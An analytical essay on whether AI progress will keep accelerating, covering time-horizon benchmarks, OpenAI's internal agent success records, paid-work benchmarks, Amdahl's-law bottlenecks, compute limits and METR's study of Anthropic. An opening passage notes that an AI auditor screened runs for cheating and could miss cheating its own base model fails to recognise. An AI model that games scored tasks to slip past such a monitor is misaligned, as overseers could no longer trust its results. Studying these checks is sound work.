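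Cheating does not seem to explain the results. An AI auditor checked every run, people confirmed the cases it flagged, and the researchers threw out the invalid solutions. The auditor flagged none of the final solutions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0. But it was based on Opus 5.5, so it could have missed cheating that Opus 5.5 doesn't recognize.

The *TasteVal* results look much better for AI than the speedrun results, partly because METR tested older models. *TasteVal* also starts from a weak solution and gives everyone the equivalent of less than two days on one chip, so easy improvements are still available. In the speedrun, a community had already spent almost two years making them.

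More importantly for forecasts, the problems in *TasteVal* are still verifiable tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made easy to check. The Researcher needs judgment to decide what to try next, but it gets a score after each solution it submits, so it quickly finds out whether the decision was good. Somebody else has already chosen the problem and defined success. Models may therefore be getting much better at directing experiments without getting better at deciding which questions are worth investigating.

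### Lower level or slower growth

On software tasks, researchers know the growth rate of models' time horizons better than the length of those horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and distort the growth rate.

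Researchers mostly know how well models do on judgment tasks, but have little data on how fast they are improving. A score of 60% on *TASTE* or a shortfall in scoring philosophy is consistent with either fast or slow progress. The shadow evaluations used two models released close together, so they don't show a trend either. Newer models did better in the speedrun, but no one can calculate a doubling time from a series that starts at zero.

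Some evidence nevertheless suggests that judgment is improving. METR's grades for evaluation design rose within a year, and newer models found real speed-ups where older ones found none. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The Decoder notes that METR's speedrun study came too early to include Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as better at checking its own work and avoiding dead ends. This evidence does not support the strong claim that models improve only at tasks with automatic scoring.

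This evidence doesn't show that judgment is improving as fast as programming, either. OpenAI's figure mixes many kinds of research work, and the speedrun and *TasteVal* are both scored automatically. Even among tasks that a computer can score, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on this setup. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change.

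Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Each score takes an expert's time, and a judge's standards can shift from year to year. Researchers could avoid the problem of shifting standards by running old and new models now and having judges score the mixed outputs without knowing which model produced each one. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of GPT-4 show that a series of scores can go back several years, as long as the old models are still available.

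Shadow evaluations are harder to extend this way because later models may learn the original paper's answer in training once it is public. Researchers therefore have to finish their comparison before publication or find new questions of similar difficulty.

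## AI on paid work, and why slow steps limit whole jobs

AI companies also have evidence about research in their records of what happened to the tasks their own staff gave to AI. The staff needed the results, and nobody designed the tasks for a benchmark.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI published records of this kind in September 2026. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and looked for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated length and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

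Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes favours those with a clear result, so the records probably contain too few tasks that require judgment. Staff seldom delegated such tasks anyway, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the agents' output.

In November OpenAI extended the records to October. Between March and October, agents' success rate doubled to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates count only tasks that agents completed on their own. The September rates also counted successes with human help, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series.

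Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. They succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That last figure matters for the idea that AI companies can cover the economy one domain at a time, because somebody has to build these environments for each domain.

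### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers only one period, so it shows no trend. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares both companies' figures with what the benchmarks would suggest. He uses 80% horizons and raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

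Naam estimates the benchmark time horizons of the models each company was using from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). He uses the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Multiplying his ratios by the workplace horizons gives the benchmark estimates he must have used.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in the company's own work | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
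| Ratio of benchmark-based estimate to workplace horizon | 33 | 41 |
| Implied benchmark-based estimate | 8.8 hours | 6.2 hours |

The two estimates differ by about half a doubling, or two to three ECI points. Google's benchmark estimate is lower than OpenAI's, but its ratio is larger because its workplace horizon is so short.

The six- and nine-hour horizons for these models are extrapolated, but extrapolation accounts for only part of the gap. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is still 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. Naam gets a ratio of more than 100 when he instead uses *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI automates its own development.

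### Whose hours count

METR's chart measures tasks by how many hours they take skilled newcomers. When METR tried problems from its own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's and Google's figures refer to the working time of their own experts, much of Naam's gap comes from comparing newcomers' hours with experts' hours. The table shows how much of the gap would remain after correcting for this.

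| Outsiders' time as a multiple of experts' time | 5 | 10 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap at OpenAI | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Remaining gap at Google | 8.2 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

Naam accepts that experts can be up to ten times faster, but replies that his gaps are much larger. By his own figures, though, most of the gap, measured in doublings, could be a difference in units, because a factor of ten accounts for 3.3 of the five doublings in a factor of 33. The correction applies in full only if the classifier estimated how long the company's experts would take, and OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time "a human" would take.

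The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are bound to fail because the request makes no sense or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. In METR's formula with β equal to 1, that makes the 80% horizon one-sixteenth of the 50% horizon, instead of a quarter. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but the result depends on how many impossible tasks he assumes. Errors in the estimated lengths have a similar effect, because some long tasks are counted as short and lower the success rate for short tasks.

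Some of the remaining gap is probably real. METR's main tasks come with unambiguous instructions and don't require dealing with other people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that the tasks' average messiness was 3.2 on METR's 16-point scale. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that a real workplace task is often tied to other tasks, its goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

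### Is the gap growing?

A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look different. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and fit METR's formula to their success rates in each month, we get a β of 1.0 in March and 0.66 in October.

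| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the recent trend on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon takes about 19 months to double. Both figures come from the same success rates. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks, but their success rate fell less steeply with task length than before, so the length of task they could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the length they could complete half the time.

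This calculation is rough because it fits a curve to only two groups of tasks, and the 80% horizons lie far below the task lengths in those groups. Rounding the success rates to whole percentages could alone move the horizons by almost a third. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he adjusted his figure upwards and these rates are unadjusted. Still, slow growth at 80% doesn't imply slow growth in general. Naam's threshold suits a forecast about work that nobody will check, but it is less suitable for research, where a method that works half the time may be well worth trying.

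Changes in what staff delegate make any trend uncertain. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and staff delegate equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 50%. A better model succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones, but staff now trust it with more hard tasks, which make up four-fifths of what they delegate. The overall rate is still 50%, although the model has improved at both kinds. Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve this, because two-hour tasks can be routine or hard.

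The bias can also run the other way. Staff may learn which requests are hopeless and stop making them, which would raise the success rate without any change in the model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change and that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the gain. A company could check for this by running each new model on a fixed sample of old requests.

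Naam criticises the *AI 2027* forecasters, but he credits them with warning that benchmark times and real working times might differ greatly, which is part of his own argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has nevertheless become more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as expecting an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, in 2027.

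### Success alone and usefulness with help

If an agent does six hours of work and a researcher spends ten minutes redirecting it, the attempt counts as a failure on a measure of unaided success, but the researcher has still saved most of a day. Agents may save time on average even when some attempts fail completely. Suppose a task takes a person six hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the person redoes the task whenever the agent fails. At OpenAI's October success rate of 35%, the average time is 1 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.9 hours, a saving of 18%. At 79%, the rate for monitoring training runs, it would be under two and a half hours.

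The time saved by delegating depends on how hard mistakes are to find. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes work that looked finished but had mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. If checking took three hours instead of one, delegating at a 35% success rate would take 6.9 hours on average, longer than doing the task by hand.

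OpenAI asked its staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its computing power. The median answers were 40% and 30%. The questions were hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents, but their answers suggest the agents are useful for more than 16-minute tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives firmer evidence from an experiment. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone did the same task, a changing mix of tasks can't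 explain the result. But the experiment was a pilot on one task with an easily measured goal, and it had no group working without AI.

### Two benchmarks of paid work

OpenAI's records cover only people who build AI. Two benchmarks are meant to cover a wider range of paid work, and their results suggest very different estimates of how much of it AI can do.

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks that professionals from 44 occupations based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

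The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including architectural drawings, animated videos and computer games. The projects took the freelancers almost 29 hours on average. Evaluators compare an AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects at launch, and IT Brew reported about 20% a year later.

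The benchmarks give different results partly because they cover different work. Most GDPval tasks call for documents, spreadsheets or presentations, which language models produce well. Many of the freelance projects require a model to produce video, sound or three-dimensional designs and to tell whether they look or sound right. GDPval also divides a job into tasks and supplies the instructions and files for each, whereas a freelance project is a complete commission.

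AI is much less likely to complete a long project than a short one when every part has to be good. Suppose a project has ten parts and AI does each acceptably 83% of the time. If its failures are independent, all ten parts will be acceptable in 0.83^10, or 16%, of projects. A client may reject the whole project because one part doesn't work. A benchmark that scores individual parts could therefore give 83%, while one that scores whole projects gives 16% for the same underlying ability.

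The two benchmarks' results are more alike on progress. The odds of success rose about fivefold on GDPval in six months and about tenfold on the Remote Labor Index in a year. These gains make it hard to maintain that AI is improving only at programming and mathematics. But on both benchmarks, evaluators can compare the AI's work with a finished human version, and the AI does not have to find out what a client wants or respond when the client changes the plan.

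### The bottleneck argument

One slow step can limit how much AI speeds up a whole job, even if AI progresses very rapidly on the rest. Suppose a job takes ten days, and AI makes nine days' worth of it ten times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days and the rest still takes one day, so the job takes 1.9 days, about 5.3 times faster than before. Even if AI did the nine days' work instantly, the job would still take a day, so the overall speedup can't exceed ten times.

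Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

The table applies the formula to different shares of a job.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

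Extending AI to more of a job can help as much as making it much faster at the parts it already does. If AI speeds up 90% of a job tenfold, the whole job gets done about 5.3 times as fast. Making AI another ten times faster on that 90% raises the overall speedup to about 9.2, and so does extending the original tenfold speedup to 99% of the job.

This connects jaggedness directly to the sigmoid. If AI's speed on nine-tenths of a job keeps doubling and the last tenth never changes, the speed of the whole job is 10s/(s + 9), where s is the speedup on the fast part. Since s grows exponentially, the job's speed follows an exact logistic curve over time, with a ceiling of ten times the original speed and an inflection point at s = 9. Benchmarks of the fast part would show steady exponential growth throughout.

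The slow step also takes up a growing share of the total time. In the ten-day job, it rose from a tenth to more than half. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate in its own research to take a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It adds that computing power may hold research back more as other limits ease.

Checking the AI's work is an obvious candidate for the slow step. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October. If a person needed an hour to review the work from each of those days, reviewing would fill most of the researcher's own day. The same article reports that OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematics on 6 October, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

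### More code than software

Researchers can test this argument in software by comparing the code people write with the products they finish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan's summary of their work, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, adds that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

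By the highest figure for activity, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding but made 1.3 times as many releases, so coding per release was about 2.2 times as high as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the releases or gone into products that weren't out yet, and some may have produced code nobody needed. Downloads didn't rise, which is evidence against a large improvement in quality, but users have limited time and may not look for new software even when it is good.

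The same kind of evidence from AI companies supports a more optimistic estimate. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa combined that figure with standard economic assumptions to argue that coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

The overall speed-up depends heavily on those assumptions. Suppose coding takes a third of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster. If every result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of only 1.4 times. Economists often assume instead that more of one input can partly make up for less of another. In the usual version of that model, researchers still spend a third of their time on coding, produce eight times as much code, and get twice as much done (8^(1/3) = 2).

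The strict version can't be right for Anthropic, because it implies that the amount of code would also have risen only 1.4-fold. The staff must have found uses for the extra code, but Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results show that such uses can be worth much less than the amount of code suggests. In the more flexible model, their figures correspond to an exponent of about a quarter, since 2.8^(1/4) is about 1.3. With that exponent, eight times as much code would be worth about 1.7 times as much.

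### Reorganising the work

People who expect rapid change reply that workers can change the sequence of steps. When one step takes almost no time, workers can do more of it to avoid the step that is still slow. Suppose a researcher has 20 ideas and used to spend a week deciding which to test, because each test took a month. If AI can run a test in a day, trying all 20 at once may be quicker than choosing. Fast tests remove much of the need for judgment about ideas, which was the bottleneck.

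There are signs of this at OpenAI. The number of experiments per researcher was higher in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, although researchers also had far more computing power. They also asked one another for less help. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. A researcher who once waited for an expert can now ask an agent, which removes the wait even if the agent is no better than the expert.

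Reorganising work to rely less on judgment may create a shortage of chips, because running 20 tests takes 20 times the computing power of running one. Researchers also need results they can trust, and a quick test of a small model may not predict what happens in a large one. Some feedback is slow for reasons that reorganising can't change. If a clinical trial has to follow patients for five years, starting more trials doesn't make any of them finish sooner.

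A job's slow steps can also become faster as AI improves. Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to tenfold only while AI can't speed up the last tenth of the work. If AI later makes that tenth twice as fast, the limit rises to twentyfold. The bottleneck argument therefore supports a forecast of lasting slow growth only for jobs with a step that AI can't speed up and people can't work around. For other jobs, it implies a delay whose length depends on how fast AI improves at the hardest step.

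## Inputs, forecasting models and expert surveys

AI progress can also slow because companies run short of inputs such as chips, money, electricity or data. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asks anyone who predicts a plateau and claims to know its causes to estimate how fast data centres will grow and algorithms will improve, and to explain where existing forecasting models go wrong. He expects everyone else to fall back on Lindy's law. He reports that forecasters who study the causes think companies can keep scaling up AI at the current rate for another few years, but are unsure whether the pace will increase after that.

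### Computing power, money and electricity

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Companies get more computing power mainly by buying more and better chips, so its growth depends heavily on how much they can spend. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for data centres. That was 77% more than in 2025, according to figures Tom's Hardware published after the first quarter. Four more years at that rate would take their spending to about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of American economic output in 2025, so growth will almost certainly slow before then.

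Computing power would still grow after spending levelled off, because chips keep improving. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year. The computing power that companies buy would then double about every nine months while spending grew by 77% a year, and about every two years once spending stopped growing. A spending limit would therefore slow the exponential growth, but a plateau would come only when chips stopped improving.

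Electricity may limit the largest sites sooner. They now draw about one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In a 2024 study of whether AI could keep scaling until 2030, Epoch AI expected power and chip production to be the tightest limits. It estimated that a single American site could get between one and five gigawatts by then. If the largest sites double their power every year, they will reach five gigawatts around the start of 2029. But companies can spread a training run over several sites, and Epoch AI concluded that runs 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030.

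### Data and better methods

Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The first year of that range has arrived. Developers have responded by training on model-generated text and on problems that can be scored automatically, so a shortage of human text limits one method of training more than training as a whole.

Better methods let developers get the same performance from less computing power. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold increase in computing power each year. Nobody has a well-supported estimate of when such improvements will run out, but researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a shortage of chips would probably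 slow these improvements too.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most recent check on these limits. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also removed METR's details about the bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

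### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord, who analysed the Lindy effect, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He argues that recent progress came partly from scaling up reinforcement learning, a cheap source of growth that companies have nearly used up. In October 2025 he estimated that they had scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training.

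They could do this because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the budget. Suppose a company spends 100 units on training a model to continue text and keeps multiplying its spending on reinforcement learning by ten.

| Spending on reinforcement learning | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of training | 100.1 | 101 | 110 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Rise in total cost from the previous step | – | 1% | 9% | 82% | 450% |

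The first tenfold increases cost almost nothing, but the last one makes the whole run more than five times as expensive. Ord estimates that another millionfold increase would cost a million times the present total, which no company could pay.

He has a similar objection to letting models reason for longer before they answer. A company pays for a larger training run once, but it pays for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model. He calculates that some models' hourly costs are already close to human wages. But the price of a given level of ability has been falling by about 90% a year. At that rate, a task that AI can do today at 100 times an affordable price would become affordable in two years. High running costs would then delay the use of new abilities but not limit how far those abilities could advance.

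*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, makes a similar forecast. It calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that this growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. The post still gives a median of three years until AGI. Someone can accept Ord's argument about costs and still expect very capable AI soon, if the slower trend is fast enough.

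### Whether AI needs a new paradigm

If present methods stop producing progress, further progress will depend on a new one. Some critics think that AI can't reach general ability without a new paradigm anyway, and that nobody can say when researchers will find it. Alexander replied to them in "New Paradigms Won't Save You" in July 2026. According to a reader's summary in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, part of his argument is that companies have little reason to look for a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling began to fail, they would all assign their researchers to the search at once. The slow pace of fundamental discoveries so far would then be a poor guide to how long the next one would take.

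Several readers answered that models still can't keep learning on the job, as people do. They cited the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system can't acquire this ability through imitation. Another reader pointed out that developers already train models in other ways, including reinforcement learning, and suspected that the obstacle is mostly commercial. If a model learned from its work at one company, that company would need its own copy, and would have to start again whenever the developer released a better model.

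Even a model that learns on the job may learn too slowly to be useful. If a person needs five to ten demonstrations of a task and a model needs 100 times as many, somebody has to show the model the task 500 to 1,000 times. A reader who raised this problem still expected models that never learn after release to change office work greatly, but less drastically than in *AI 2027*.

Other readers doubted that models can do what they called "hyperpolation", which means extending a known pattern into a dimension that the known cases don't cover. Extrapolation, by contrast, extends the pattern to new cases. Creative research sometimes requires hyperpolation, but one reader replied that people find it hard too.

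The commenters also disagreed about how much a missing ability would matter. Some thought AI that could replace most office workers would transform the economy even if it failed at a few odd tasks. One replied that AI that needs people to teach it new tasks might automate 90% of intellectual work and still be unable to improve itself. Neither side offered measurements. The closest evidence is mixed. GPT-5 couldn't store long-term memories, but better software for keeping track of past work raised scores on ARC-AGI-3.

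### METR's study of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, taking the closest look anyone outside an AI company has had at whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also saw internal test scores, training data on several generations of models, staff numbers and records of AI use.

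METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR combined this with its other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

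The estimate depends on how analysts handle a few models. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines an earlier version of the calculation, which Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April. If the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year. If it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose 4.28-fold, because Mythos Preview then accounts for almost all of the new trend.

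Ord thinks that much larger training runs, like the one that produced Mythos, usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Mythos Preview scored about eight points more than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, while the old trend would have added 2.6 points in that time. Subtracting the extra 5.4 points from a year's growth at 1.9 times the old rate leaves about 1.55 times the old rate.

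This objection was even stronger in the spring. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR has since added three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. Later models that stay on the steeper line are evidence against a single jump, but only Anthropic and METR can test these models.

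Progress across all AI companies has sped up less. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4. In Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, the best score on the public index had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no comparable acceleration in the past year. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 28.8 means one every 2.1 months. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, as Naam argues. METR considers that possible, but suggests that Anthropic may also have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

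### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, this would mean that without AI's help it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence for AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

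Part of the public evidence is that progress sped up around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR is also confident that training compute did not begin to grow faster. Steady compute growth may still account for much of Anthropic's overall progress, but it can't by itself explain the speedup. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

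Staff reports point in the same direction but are hard to interpret. In informal polls, people who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gives these quick answers little weight, but they don't contradict its estimate. Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55% of the company's work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed doubles. Researchers told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training.

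According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. Their explanation may overlap with METR's. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies can also spend more on experiments, data, staff or running their own AI models. An economist could count spending on AI agents as an input, while METR could count it as AI assistance. The two explanations still lead to different forecasts. An acceleration that depends on ever faster growth in spending will end when companies can no longer afford it, whereas one that comes from better AI could continue with a steady budget.

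Readers can't settle the question from the public report. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers go faster. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, so criticism of them misses the main argument. He may be right, but the public then has to trust METR's judgment more than METR itself considers ideal. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and concedes that the redactions make them harder to check.

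Even the unredacted evidence would not show that all abilities improved twice as fast. The index covers easily checked tasks, which METR lists as one reason it may overestimate the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic's scores grew slowly before October 2025, which makes the recent rate look faster. METR also gives reasons it may be underestimating the acceleration, including signs that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. For instance, scores on mathematics tests had not sped up much even as AI began to settle famous open problems.

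### From measured tasks to whole jobs

To predict when AI will do a whole job, forecasters have to decide what test result would be good enough. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, makes this choice explicit in the fuller model it released at the end of 2025. The model's first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at an AI company. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon, and users choose how long the horizon must be for AI to reach that milestone.

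The required-horizon parameter accounts for the gap between benchmarks and real work. If METR's tasks were just like a programmer's real work, a horizon of a few weeks or months might be enough. Someone who thinks real projects are much messier should require a horizon of many years, so that a model can do the job even if it performs far worse on real projects than on the benchmark.

A simplified calculation shows how much the choice matters. It starts from the 80% horizon of about four hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and assumes that the first doubling takes four months. In the middle column, the doubling time stays at four months. In the last column, it shrinks by 10% with each doubling, because the AI Futures Project thinks successive doublings may get easier.

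| Required 80% horizon | Months needed with steady doublings | Months needed with faster and faster doublings |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 22 | 17 |
| One working year | 36 | 24 |
| Ten working years | 49 | 29 |
| 100 working years | 62 | 32 |

If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, raising the required horizon from a month to a century delays the automated coder by almost three and a half years, from early 2028 to mid-2031. If the doublings accelerate, the same change delays it by only 15 months. If that acceleration continued, the time horizon would become infinite after 40 months, so the required horizon would hardly matter. METR's data can't settle whether the doublings will accelerate or what horizon is required. They contain no tasks longer than 30 hours, and nobody has observed the time horizon of an AI that has replaced a company's programmers.

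Coding is also only the start of the forecast. The model's later stages depend on how quickly AI's research taste improves. *TasteVal* offers some evidence about this for well-defined problems, but almost none for choosing which problems to work on.

Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's records of who leads its research rather than from the time horizon. He projects that Claude will lead most internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. This method has the advantage of using real work. But the share of research Claude leads can't exceed 100%, and the last tasks people hand over are likely to be the ones AI does worst.

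### Normal technology and the expert panel

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the slow steps happen outside the AI companies. They distinguish between new methods, useful products, and the long process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to rearrange buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, with people remaining in control of it.

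Their forecast is compatible with almost any growth rate on METR's chart, because hospitals and courts don't reorganise any faster when a model's time horizon doubles. The AI Futures Project would reply that an AI company needs nobody's permission to automate its own research, and that the resulting AI could then speed up everything else. The disagreement depends on how much AI can learn inside a data centre. If AI has to practise on real patients, customers and colleagues to become good at dealing with them, slow adoption also limits what AI can do.

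The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. In spring 2026, the median respondent on its expert panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The panel's definition of AGI helps explain such late dates. It requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, so a single occupation where AI lags would delay AGI, however quickly AI progressed in the others. Someone could therefore expect AI to automate most programming by 2028 and give a date in the 2040s for AGI without contradicting themselves.

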